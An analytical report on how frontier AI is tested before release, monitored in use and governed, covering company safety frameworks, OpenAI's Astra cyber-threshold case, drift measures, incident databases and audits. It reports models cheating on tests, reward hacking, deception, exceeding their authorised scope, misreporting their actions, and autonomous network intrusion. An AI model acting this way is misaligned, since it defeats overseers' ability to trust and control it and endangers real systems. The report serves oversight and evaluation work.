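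The network also recommends that testers run several trials per question, record whether safeguards were on, and focus on the worst results rather than the average when assessing risk. Testers should read the transcripts for cheating, such as searching for the answers online or removing a check the model is failing. If a model writes that it seems to be in a test, testers should report that with the score. A model may also recognise a test without writing that it has, and the network says that measuring this remains an open research problem.

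The guidance is sound but fairly narrow. It covers automated tests of ability and leaves out agents, safeguards, assessment by experts and tests of how a model tends to behave. OpenAI's most important release decisions of 2026 depended on these omitted kinds of test. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network will pay particular attention to agents in its next guidance. It also relays advice from the French institute, INESIA, that evaluators with limited resources should first establish which results would change the next step. A capability threshold establishes this in advance, provided the company sticks to it.

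### What twelve companies have promised

METR proposed such policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that companies had published by December 2025 and records which of them contain each part of the process.

| Commitment | Policies that include it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 of 12 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
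| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 of 12 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 of 12 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Full elicitation in tests | 7 of 12 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

Only six companies had all four: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. The gaps in the other policies matter because the parts depend on one another. Naver had conditions for halting deployment and NVIDIA had conditions for halting development, but neither had a capability threshold to trigger the halt. Magic and xAI had thresholds but no commitment to full elicitation. Both also rely heavily on benchmark scores, as METR notes, so a poorly elicited score would do the most damage under policies like theirs.

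The wording of the policies behind the counts also varies. Meta's policy was to stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold if the company could not mitigate the risk. Amazon committed to applying safeguards once a model crossed a threshold. Google DeepMind defined its thresholds as the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by the main foreseeable routes, with separate sets for misuse, for AI research and for models that act against their developers' intentions. Microsoft graded abilities from low to critical by description rather than by score, because it wanted flexibility while the science was at an early stage. xAI listed numerical thresholds that it "may utilize," wording that does not commit it to using them.

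Two of the most important policies have since changed or begun to change. METR's entry for Anthropic describes a version from before February 2026, when the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was revising its framework, though it was still applying its 2025 thresholds in September. Some of these policies now also have legal force, because California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

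Critics have long objected that the promises are too vague to hold anyone to. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch praised the 2025 version for connecting tests and safeguards more clearly than the old one. But it found almost nothing on how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked, and noted that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical abilities. It concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment." In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this and told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied with the law. A company will probably win most such disputes if it writes the rule, interprets it and judges its own compliance.

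### The first "Critical" model

OpenAI had to apply its strictest rule for the first time in August 2026. On 7 August it announced that preliminary tests had not allowed it to rule out Critical cyber ability in an upcoming model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would expand its safety testing and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI acted before it knew whether the model had crossed the threshold. Acting first is right when the harm cannot be undone, because otherwise the company would keep developing the model while it waited for proof.

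The later tests followed much of the network's advice. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led trials, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

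In the same document OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release. The evidence included a test of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, in which Astra refused 91.5% of the attempts and Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also used separate classifiers to check for misuse and limited who could use the most advanced cyber functions. In another test, it put the hardest tasks from the Hugging Face evaluation into a simulation with tempting ways to cheat. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. A refusal rate of 91.5% may be adequate for a hosted model with other defences, but it would give little protection if the weights were published, because a user could retrain the model not to refuse.

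The halt was partial and short. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, gradually moved the rest of its work under stricter controls, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical rating. The framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet the standard, and OpenAI decides when it has done so. In 2025 it expected to update the framework before any model reached this level, but the update was still under way when Astra came close. The critics were right that the most important part was missing. But OpenAI did delay a flagship model and accept other burdens, including monitoring that it estimates uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it covers.

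An outside check on the rating followed on 1 December. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that had passed through a security design review and contained no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra, the November successor to GPT-6 Astra, broke in on all 12 attempts. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes, at an estimated computing cost of $50. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI considers this support for the Critical rating of both Astra models. OpenAI had rated Sol only High, so AISI's test, which used different tasks, separated the three models in the same way as OpenAI's thresholds.

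Other evidence makes the threshold look less exact. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, another outside evaluation, found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not successfully attack any fully hardened targets. OpenAI defines Critical ability in terms of hardened targets. The disagreement is probably over how hardened a target must be to count, which the framework doesn't specify. OpenAI chose the more cautious rating, which looks right given AISI's result.

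Both Astra models were already public when AISI published. That is not in itself a breach, because a Critical rating requires safeguards during development and before release but does not forbid release. AISI's results don't show whether the safeguards were good enough, because its staff had switched them off. The network also had no defenders, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The results are strong evidence of the model's ability, but the public must rely mostly on OpenAI to know whether the safeguards are adequate. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. Attackers may not always face the safeguards, particularly if another developer publishes the weights of a model this capable.

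### The model OpenAI did not release

The clearest case of a test stopping a product came on 28 September, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). She said it showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its assigned task without checking back for instructions. *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and the other on reporting what it had done.

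These tests measured how the model tended to behave, not how much it could do. Under OpenAI's framework, one possible safeguard for a model with dangerous abilities is evidence that it shows "sufficiently minimal" signs of deception or similar behaviour. The framework sets no figure for this, so OpenAI used its own judgement. Its decision went against its immediate commercial interest, as its annual developer event was the next day. Jackson (2026) gives the company credit for the decision in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, and notes that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models after the delay.

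Comparing a model with its predecessor is a weak standard, however, if the predecessor has the same fault. AISI found the predecessor here, GPT-6 Astra, more prone to unsanctioned attacks than earlier OpenAI models. On 1 September OpenAI had called it the company's most aligned model yet, partly because it had never acted on the temptation in OpenAI's own simulation. Each result may be accurate for its own scenario, but a release decision based on one developer's scenarios can miss faults that another tester would find. This problem is separate from whether tests predict behaviour in ordinary use.

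OpenAI planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model. Seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1, it published the GPT-6.2 System Card (2026), its safety report on the next release. A developer ought to fix a model and test it again, but because of the risk of memorisation, the second result is much stronger evidence if some of the tests are new or if somebody outside the company ran them.

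OpenAI has also moved some of its tests earlier. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before internal use, and monitoring of everything the model does inside the company. This follows from the argument about control. The Hugging Face breach happened before any release, so a test at the point of public release comes too late for a model that can attack outside systems.

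### The cost of stopping alone

A halt hurts the developer most when its rivals carry on. In August 2026, as OpenAI paused some of its work, Anthropic maintained that its safety measures were strong enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic may have been right about its own models, but six months earlier it had given up its unilateral commitments to pause, so a pause now depends more on what the company decides at the time.

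A serious argument for giving up such a promise is that if one careful developer stops and the others don't, the dangerous abilities arrive anyway, and the careful developer has less influence over how the industry handles them. OpenAI's framework makes a limited allowance for this problem. If another company releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other company.

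But every developer can reason this way, and a promise to stop that lapses whenever a rival continues will rarely stop anyone in a close race. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a public statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company." According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories accuse the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited the February decision as part of their case. OpenAI's conditions are a better answer to the objection than dropping the commitment would be, because outsiders would at least learn that the company had lowered its standard, and why.

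Jackson takes the objection further, arguing that no private company should make the decision. Even if OpenAI keeps behaving sensibly, Anthropic might take advantage of any delay, and companies that are behind have strong reasons to ignore safety concerns to catch up. Jackson wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. Tests before release would remain the main safeguard, but a company that loses money by stopping would no longer make the final decision.

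## The case for relying on monitoring of systems in use

Jackson's proposal would let governments decide whether to release a model, but the decision would still depend on tests designed before the public had used it. People who put monitoring first doubt that such tests can provide enough evidence, whoever runs them. The public uses AI in too many ways to test in advance, the systems and their surroundings keep changing, and some harms become visible only across many users.

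*Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) compares the varied uses of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) to "off-label" prescribing, in which doctors prescribe a drug for a purpose its approval does not cover. Nobody can reliably predict the side effects of off-label use, especially in groups that took little part in the trials. The effects of generative AI are even harder to predict, because developers deliberately leave open what people will use it for. And by December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations took account of how people interact with the system.

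More realistic tests would help, but some relevant context exists only when a system is in use. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses phishing as an example. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a thief. Recognising the attack requires seeing the other steps, such as collecting employees' personal details and logging in with stolen passwords. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue that the main defences belong outside the model, for instance in email filters and browsers, and call for monitoring how people use AI and how it fails.

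Systems also change after testing ends. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that people now add a good deal of ability to a model after its training. They let it spend more computation on each answer, connect it to tools and a lasting memory, or compress it to run on a home computer. A test of the bare model can't cover versions that nobody has built yet. Conditions change too. According to *Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026), a guide for hospitals, the COVID-19 pandemic altered patients, treatments and record-keeping so quickly that many clinical models were soon working in conditions unlike their training data, though their predictions looked as confident as before.

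Other harms are hard to see in any single case. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) gives the example of job applications. If many companies screen CVs with the same few AI systems, one system's bias can shut the same applicants out of a whole industry, although each rejection may look defensible on its own. A test can reveal the bias, but finding out how many employers depend on the system requires data on its use. Stein and colleagues want governments to collect and connect information on where companies have built models into products, how people use those products, and what harm follows.

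Few people who hold this view would give up testing before release. Weidinger and colleagues note that finding a risk early allows cheaper and more thorough fixes. Narayanan and Kapoor are more sceptical of approaches that rely on foresight, which they think suit AI poorly because its risks are so hard to identify before deployment.

### Lessons from medicines and aviation

In medicine, monitoring has found a side effect that trials had missed. Reports to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, a US database, helped researchers discover that some people developed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after a COVID-19 vaccine. According to Weidinger and colleagues, this led to a warning and to new dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected. Monitoring data can also improve later tests. After reports to another US database showed that some medical devices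 failed more often for certain racial groups, the health authorities issued guidance on whom device makers should include in trials.

Aviation monitoring also covers near misses, so people can learn about a weakness before anyone gets hurt. This partly answers the complaint that monitoring has to wait for a disaster. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) explains that aviation databases record both accidents, which cause serious damage or casualties, and incidents, which are near misses that expose a weakness. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls for better monitoring of AI after release, citing the confidential reporting system that NASA runs for the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

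The comparison with drugs gives less support to relying on monitoring alone. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues favour reporting systems for AI, but in the drug history they recount, mandatory testing came first. More than 100 people died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, which its maker had sold without any safety testing. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of safety before sale, and it did not oblige companies to report adverse reactions until 1962. Drug monitoring therefore works on products that have already passed strict trials, which most AI products have not.

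Reports also achieve little unless somebody has the means to act on them. Stein and colleagues note that accident investigation by transport safety boards has sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries. Unlike a drug, which keeps the same formula for years, an AI system may change every few weeks, so a person who reports a harm may not know which version caused it.

### How monitoring works

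Monitoring starts with logs. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) divides a system into five layers where something can go wrong: data preparation, the model's output, an agent's actions, the computers that run the system, and the work in which people use the result. A useful log for the triage assistant would link the nurse's note, the model version, the proposed level, the nurse's decision and the later diagnosis. An agent's log should include every tool use, because an agent can reach a correct answer through an unsafe action.

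The usual software checks measure whether a program responds, how quickly, and how often it returns an error. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that a language model can pass all three while giving systematically wrong answers to one group of users. It recommends also tracking the length of answers, their similarity to earlier ones, and the age of the documents the system retrieves. These measures don't prove that an answer is right, but a sudden change in any of them gives staff a reason to investigate.

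Staff can't read everything, so they take samples. A random sample lets them estimate how common a failure is. A sample aimed at risky cases, such as children with very short notes, will turn up more failures but distort the estimate of the overall rate. A hospital that wants both to estimate the rate and to find more failures needs both samples.

Automated classifiers extend the work to far more cases. Staff write a definition of the failure, and a program, often another language model, labels each sampled case against it. Reviewers then read the flagged cases and check some of the classifier's labels against their own. The number of false alarms reviewers can handle limits how sensitive the classifier should be, as the example of the medicines assistant showed.

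People who work with the system also produce evidence, often without meaning to. *Evaluation and Monitoring* recommends tracking how often staff override a recommendation. If nurses reject a third of the assistant's proposals, either the proposals are poor or the screen presents good ones badly, and the hospital has to talk to the nurses to find out which. A very low override rate isn't necessarily reassuring, since nurses may have stopped checking the proposals.

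Users can also report problems directly, but those who do are not typical. A participant in the workshops behind the report by Rao and colleagues warned that people mostly ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Patients whom the assistant ranks too low may never learn that software was involved, so they would not know to report a problem.

Field studies can reveal effects that logs don't record. Researchers watch people use a system in their ordinary work or study, and may interview them or follow them for months. *CIRCLE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI in real settings, describes how this might work in education. Software can collect usage patterns and learning outcomes, while monitoring individual students and teachers also covers changes in their motivation and in how much they trust the AI's advice. Field studies are slow, though. One workshop participant complained to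 Rao and colleagues that an organisation can take months to approve even a study that is exempt from full ethical review.

### Drift and how to measure it

*Evaluation and Monitoring* distinguishes three kinds of drift that each need a different repair. In covariate drift, the inputs change, as when a new retirement home opens near the hospital and the patients get older. In concept drift, the inputs may look the same but the correct output changes, as when a new infection makes a mild cough more dangerous. In a data-pipeline failure, the patients and their illnesses stay the same but a technical change corrupts the model's inputs. If an update to the records system switches temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit, the hospital needs to fix the software and can leave the model unchanged.

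One common measure of covariate drift is the population stability index (PSI). The hospital sorts its patients into groups, records each group's share during a baseline period, and compares those shares with the current ones:

PSI = Σ (oᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(oᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the expected share of group i, oᵢ is the observed share, and ln is the natural logarithm. A group adds a positive amount if its share has changed in either direction, and nothing otherwise. In an invented example, the hospital expects 50% of its patients to be under 50, 30% to be between 50 and 74, and 20% to be 75 or older. The observed shares this month are 40%, 30% and 30%.

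| Age group | Expected | Observed | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.8) ≈ 0.022 |
| 50–74 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 75 and over | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(1.5) ≈ 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | about 0.06 |

A common alert level is 0.1, so the hospital gets no alert, even though the oldest group's share of its patients has grown by half. If the assistant under-triages 1% of the youngest group, 2% of the middle group and 10% of the oldest, its overall rate of under-triage has risen from 3.1% to 4.0%. The index does not reflect this rise because it does not include how often, or how badly, the system fails in each group.

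The PSI also doesn't detect concept drift. Suppose the shares stay at 50%, 30% and 20%, but a new infection that starts mildly in old people doubles the assistant's error rate among them. The PSI is zero, even though under-triage has risen to 5.1%. The formula also leaves out the number of patients, so a shift among 50 patients, which could easily be chance, gives the same result as the same shift among 50,000.

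A hospital can make better use of the index by calculating it for several features and setting a lower alert level for high-risk groups. To find concept drift, it still has to compare the assistant's proposals with the patients' eventual diagnoses, and the vendor probably doesn't have those records. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) assigns drift tracking to developers and safety checks in clinical work to hospitals, and warns that if each organisation holds its data separately, this may limit what either can find.

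### A developer's study of its own traffic

Chatbot developers have a different problem, because much of their enormous record of use is private. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI has studied such records. The team analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They mainly wanted to forecast a new model's behaviour by having it answer old conversations, but they also measured what the models did after release.

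The researchers took conversations only from users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Software removed account details and identifying information before the analysis. A language model then checked the last answer in each conversation for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden sexual content and deceiving the user about tool use. The researchers published only overall rates and statistical comparisons.

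Developers have reason to keep measuring a model in use, because forecasts can be far off and tests can miss rare behaviours. GPT-5.4 engaged in what the team calls "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how training rewards a model), in 35.2 of every 100,000 cases. Before looking at the measurements from live use, the team had forecast 1.7. At the measured rate, even a perfectly representative test of 3,000 cases would have about a one-in-three chance of containing no examples, whereas a million conversations would contain about 350.

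The team also found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during a single model's time in service than between one model and the next. Williams and colleagues caution that OpenAI had changed the standing instructions and other settings during that time, so the variation may not come from the models or their users. This makes the cause harder to isolate, but it is also a good reason for monitoring, because users face the whole system, including settings that changed after the tests.

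The study's main limitation is that it left out business customers, programmers who reach the models through their own software, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, temporary chats and any conversation with an attached file, so it missed much of the most consequential work. Another OpenAI model, which can make mistakes, graded the answers without information about what the user did next. Rao and colleagues cite similar cautions about Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying use, which its developers say cannot establish for certain what users intend or directly show the full effects on society.

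Removing names doesn't make conversations anonymous either. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) warns that unusual wording or details can identify a person, and recommends limiting who has access to the data and how much of it they keep. Microsoft researchers took further precautions in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a long-term study of conversations with Bing Copilot. After running classifiers on the text, they analyzed only the resulting labels and measurements, and reported nothing about groups of 200 users or fewer. These precautions protect individuals better, but they can also hide a harm that affects only a few dozen people.

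Outsiders can't repeat such a study on a company's private records. However, Williams and colleagues found that forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, were weaker but still informative, so independent researchers could do part of the work.

### Incident databases

A developer's logs usually end with the conversation, so evidence of what happened to people afterwards has to come from other sources. One such source is an incident database, which collects reports of harm or near-harm so that investigators can look for patterns. Gailmard and colleagues compare 11 reporting systems, most of them run by US government agencies. Four of these systems show how much the arrangements differ.

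| System | Who reports | Protection for those who report | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (drugs) | Manufacturers must; clinicians and patients may | Clinicians who report voluntarily are shielded from civil liability | Food and Drug Administration |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Voluntary | Shield from civil liability and immunity from FAA penalties | NASA, with the FAA |
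| Early Warning Reporting (vehicles) | Manufacturers must | Reports may be anonymous | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration |
| AI Incident Database | Voluntary | No formal protection | Non-governmental organisations |

The AI Incident Database lacks the features that make the others work, a duty to report and protection for people who do. Its entries come from news reports, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, so journalists' choices shape what it contains. It may include a chatbot's bizarre remark but omit many errors in benefit claims that received no press coverage.

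Even a complete list of incidents would not measure risk, because a product with ten times as many users can produce more reports even if it is safer. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues tested the reliability of the AI Incident Database on self-driving cars, where California requires companies to report incidents to the state. They tried to identify the phase that incidents had reached, as epidemiologists do with an outbreak, using the database and the state's records separately. The two sets of results agreed with a kappa of only 0.062, hardly better than chance. Experts who read the same data found turning points that the statistics had missed, so the entries are still useful to people who study them closely.

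Gailmard and colleagues propose starting with a requirement that developers report a narrow set of severe events. Anyone could report lesser ones voluntarily. This seems sensible, because a broad duty would flood the agency with trivial reports, while a purely voluntary system would miss many serious ones. The agency would also need investigators to work out what caused each incident and what several incidents have in common, because, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) stresses, collecting reports does not by itself reduce risk.

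### What NIST learned from practitioners

NIST AI 800-4, which Rao and colleagues published in March 2026, is the broadest survey of these difficulties. They held three online workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts in all. One included 33 experts from federal agencies, another 26 from universities, companies and civil society, and the largest 157 members of a NIST consortium. Staff took notes and sorted the participants' remarks by theme.

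They also reviewed 87 papers, starting from 23 and adding more through citations and participants' suggestions. They kept papers that described real cases of monitoring or advanced its methods. They derived six categories from both sources.

| Category | What people monitor | A main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Detecting drift without reliable correct answers |
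| Operations | Whether the service runs consistently | Logs scattered across many computers |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, and whether its output is clear and of good quality | Little research on how users and systems change each other |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | Detecting deceptive behaviour by the system |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and other rules | Little tracking of users who break the terms of service |
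| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people and society | No settled measures of benefit to people |

Other difficulties applied across the categories. Participants wanted trusted standards for methods and tools, and several said it was often unclear what to monitor. They also said that information was poorly shared. Developers may not know how customers use their models, customers can't see inside the models, and neither has much incentive to publish incidents. One participant didn't know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Employers also can't see what staff do with AI through personal accounts.

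Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop participants' remarks than of the literature, while security made up a smaller share. Few remarks or papers dealt with operations or compliance. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors. They list six difficulties in that area and one specific to security, though several security problems also appear among the general difficulties. Participants wanted to know, for instance, whether a system's users were doctors or children, since that changes what is at stake. The comparison between the workshop and the literature is only suggestive, because it sets individual remarks against whole papers, and different participants might have shifted the balance.

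The evidence is more than a year old, and companies have deployed many more agents since. Newer work suggests that proven methods are still scarce. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring method or tool. Only nine of the 78 had evaluated it in a live system, and 45 contained no formal evaluation. The case for monitoring as the main safeguard therefore rests more on the limits of testing than on proof that current monitors work well.

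### Harms that cannot wait for an alert

The objection to relying on monitoring that is still hardest to answer is that some harms are irreversible. If a model helps someone release a dangerous virus, an incident report comes too late to prevent the release.

In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan reply that holding a model back doesn't prevent such harm for long, because models with published weights catch up with the most capable ones within months. They argue that governments should focus on resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, by finding and fixing flaws in hospitals and power grids, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and building early warning systems. Monitoring would then cover the likely targets as well as the AI.

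They are probably right that a delay isn't enough of a defence on its own. But they accept that tests before release could give defenders more time to prepare. That time is more valuable now that a model can break into a hardened network for about the price of a dinner.

Published weights are a problem for monitoring too. When people run a model on their own machines, no company sees the conversations, so investigators have to rely on effects they can observe elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor favour wide access to models, including open ones, but acknowledge that proprietary models may be easier to monitor.

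Ansari surveys 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models in use. Major providers already run the basic technology for 15 of them, but these count as ready only if the organisation running the model cooperates and its users have limited skill. Ansari rates none of the 20 as adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

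## The case for putting legal and organisational duties first

Ansari's ratings, like most testing and monitoring, depend on the cooperation of whoever runs the model, as AISI found when Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1. People who put governance first see this dependence as the weakest point of the arrangement. Tests protect nobody if the developer may skip them, hide the results or release the model anyway, and alerts achieve nothing if the person who reads them has no duty to respond. Better methods don't help with this, because a company can ignore accurate results just as easily.

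Competition strengthens the argument, because a voluntary promise to stop is hard to keep while rivals carry on. A legal duty binds the rivals too, at least those that sell in the same market, so a careful developer loses less by obeying it. The duty also stays in place when the managers who believed in the promise leave.

Duties also make companies disclose information they would otherwise keep private. In the opening findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, the California Legislature acknowledges that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily. But it concludes that not all developers report enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public, and that reporting must therefore be mandatory. The gaps METR found in the companies' policies support this conclusion.

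### Paperwork and immature methods

Critics accept that somebody has to act, but doubt that legal duties make this happen. Documents are easier to produce and inspect than safety, so companies have reason to put their effort into the documents. An official can confirm in an afternoon that a vendor has a risk register and a signed test plan, but judging whether the tests were any good might take a specialist weeks. Rules can also lock in methods that are still immature. If a 2023 law had named a particular benchmark, it would probably now require developers to run a test that almost every model passes.

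The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, provides some evidence for the critics. It acknowledges that late standards and late national arrangements made the compliance burden "heavier than expected." The European Commission explains that the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed their August 2025 deadline. Their standards are voluntary, but they set out what companies should do and what authorities should check, so without them companies had no agreed way to meet their duty.

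The amendment also softened a duty that had applied since February 2025. Organisations that build or use AI had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. Now they must take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level. A training session with an attendance sheet might be enough to comply, roughly as the critics predicted.

Supporters reply that a law can specify who must act and by when without prescribing the method. The amended AI Act still requires providers of high-risk systems to have a monitoring plan, but the Commission will now publish a voluntary template instead of imposing a binding one. SB 53 leaves developers more freedom. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, it sets no particular standards and requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

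This reply works well for reporting, because a deadline for reporting an accident doesn't go out of date when testing methods improve. It is weaker for testing, because a company that can choose its own method may choose an easy one, and the more freedom a rule allows, the harder it is for an official to prove a breach.

### Owners, sign-off and management systems

Many of these duties can exist without any law. The simplest is to name a risk owner, one person who answers for a given risk. At the hospital with the triage assistant, the head of emergency nursing might own the risk of under-triage, and the IT director the risk of an outage. Without named owners, the vendor may assume the hospital is tracking under-triage while the hospital assumes the vendor is. An owner also needs the authority to restrict the system and the budget to investigate it, because otherwise they can be blamed for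 a failure but can do little to prevent it.

Release sign-off requires someone to accept the remaining risk before the system goes live. A useful sign-off form records which version the hospital tested, what failures it found and what conditions apply, such as use for adults only. The person who signs should not be a manager whose bonus depends on the launch date. The approval should also expire. AISI's staff had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models, and an approval that lapsed with each new generation would have forced them to reconsider that risk before the July test.

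A management system ties such routines together. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, applies to AI the approach that companies already use for quality and information security. The organisation decides which activities the management system covers, and its leaders set a policy and assign roles. Staff assess the risks, including the effects on people outside the organisation, then choose controls and record why they left any out. They measure the results, run internal audits, report to senior managers, correct what went wrong and then repeat the cycle.

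An outside body can certify that an organisation meets the standard, but the certificate covers the organisation's routines and does not limit the error rate of its products. A vendor could hold one while its assistant under-triaged 12% of patients, as long as the vendor measured the problem and followed its own procedures for handling it. The certificate is still of some use to a hospital choosing between vendors, because it is evidence that a complaint will reach somebody whose job is to deal with it.

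### Internal audit

Internal auditors are employees or contractors who check an organisation's controls and report directly to its board, so the managers they examine find it harder to suppress the results. Listed companies, banks and public bodies routinely have them. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found that frontier developers commission outside tests of particular models and hold security certificates, but found little evidence that anyone checks the whole company's governance or its compliance with its own safety framework.

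They distinguish three levels at which auditors could work, and rate each one.

| Level | What auditors examine | How fast findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests for dangerous abilities and filters against misuse are reliable | Fast | High |
| System | Access controls, logging, monitoring and incident response | At a medium rate | Medium |
| Governance | Who may release, escalate or override, and how the board oversees them | Slowly | Low |

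These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but they give some support to putting governance first, since audits at that level are the cheapest and their findings last longest. However, these audits also examine the danger least directly, since a board can keep perfect minutes and still approve a harmful model. Gomez and colleagues consider combining all three levels the most resilient approach, because auditors at one level may catch a decline at another, though it costs the most.

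The timing of audits is a particular problem for frontier developers. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so about three would come out between annual audits. More frequent audits would burden the safety teams whose work the auditors want to protect.

Access is also difficult because auditors need technical records to judge the tests, but every extra person with access makes a leak more likely. Employees can see more at less risk, while outsiders are more independent. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed team, in which an internal chief audit executive works with outside specialists and each sees only what the task requires.

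### Checking a test without repeating it

An audit of the triage assistant could start from the sign-off form for the version nurses are using today and work backwards. The auditor would check whether the version number matches the one on the test report, and whether the board set its 5% limit on under-triage before anyone saw the results. The auditor would also check whether there are separate figures for children, as the board required, and whether testers recorded their reasons for excluding any cases. The auditor might rescore 20 of the recorded answers to see whether the reported figure follows from them, but does not need to rerun all 500 cases.

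For monitoring, the auditor can take a random sample of past alerts and check what staff did about each one. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the hospital had thousands of alerts last year and staff ignored 5% of them. If the auditor reads 60, the chance of finding at least one ignored alert is:

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

If staff had ignored only 1% of alerts, the chance of finding an ignored one in a sample of 60 would fall to about 45%, so a clean sample is fair evidence against widespread neglect but poor evidence against occasional lapses. When the auditor finds an ignored alert, its history is often more useful than the count. It might show that alerts after midnight go to an inbox that nobody reads until Monday.

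The auditor also asks when somebody last fed known failures into the monitor and how many it caught. If the hospital has no record of this, the auditor has found a serious gap without measuring anything. Such an audit can't establish whether the hospital chose the right test. An auditor may confirm that agreement with senior nurses reached 94%, as reported, even though the nurses were missing the same patients.

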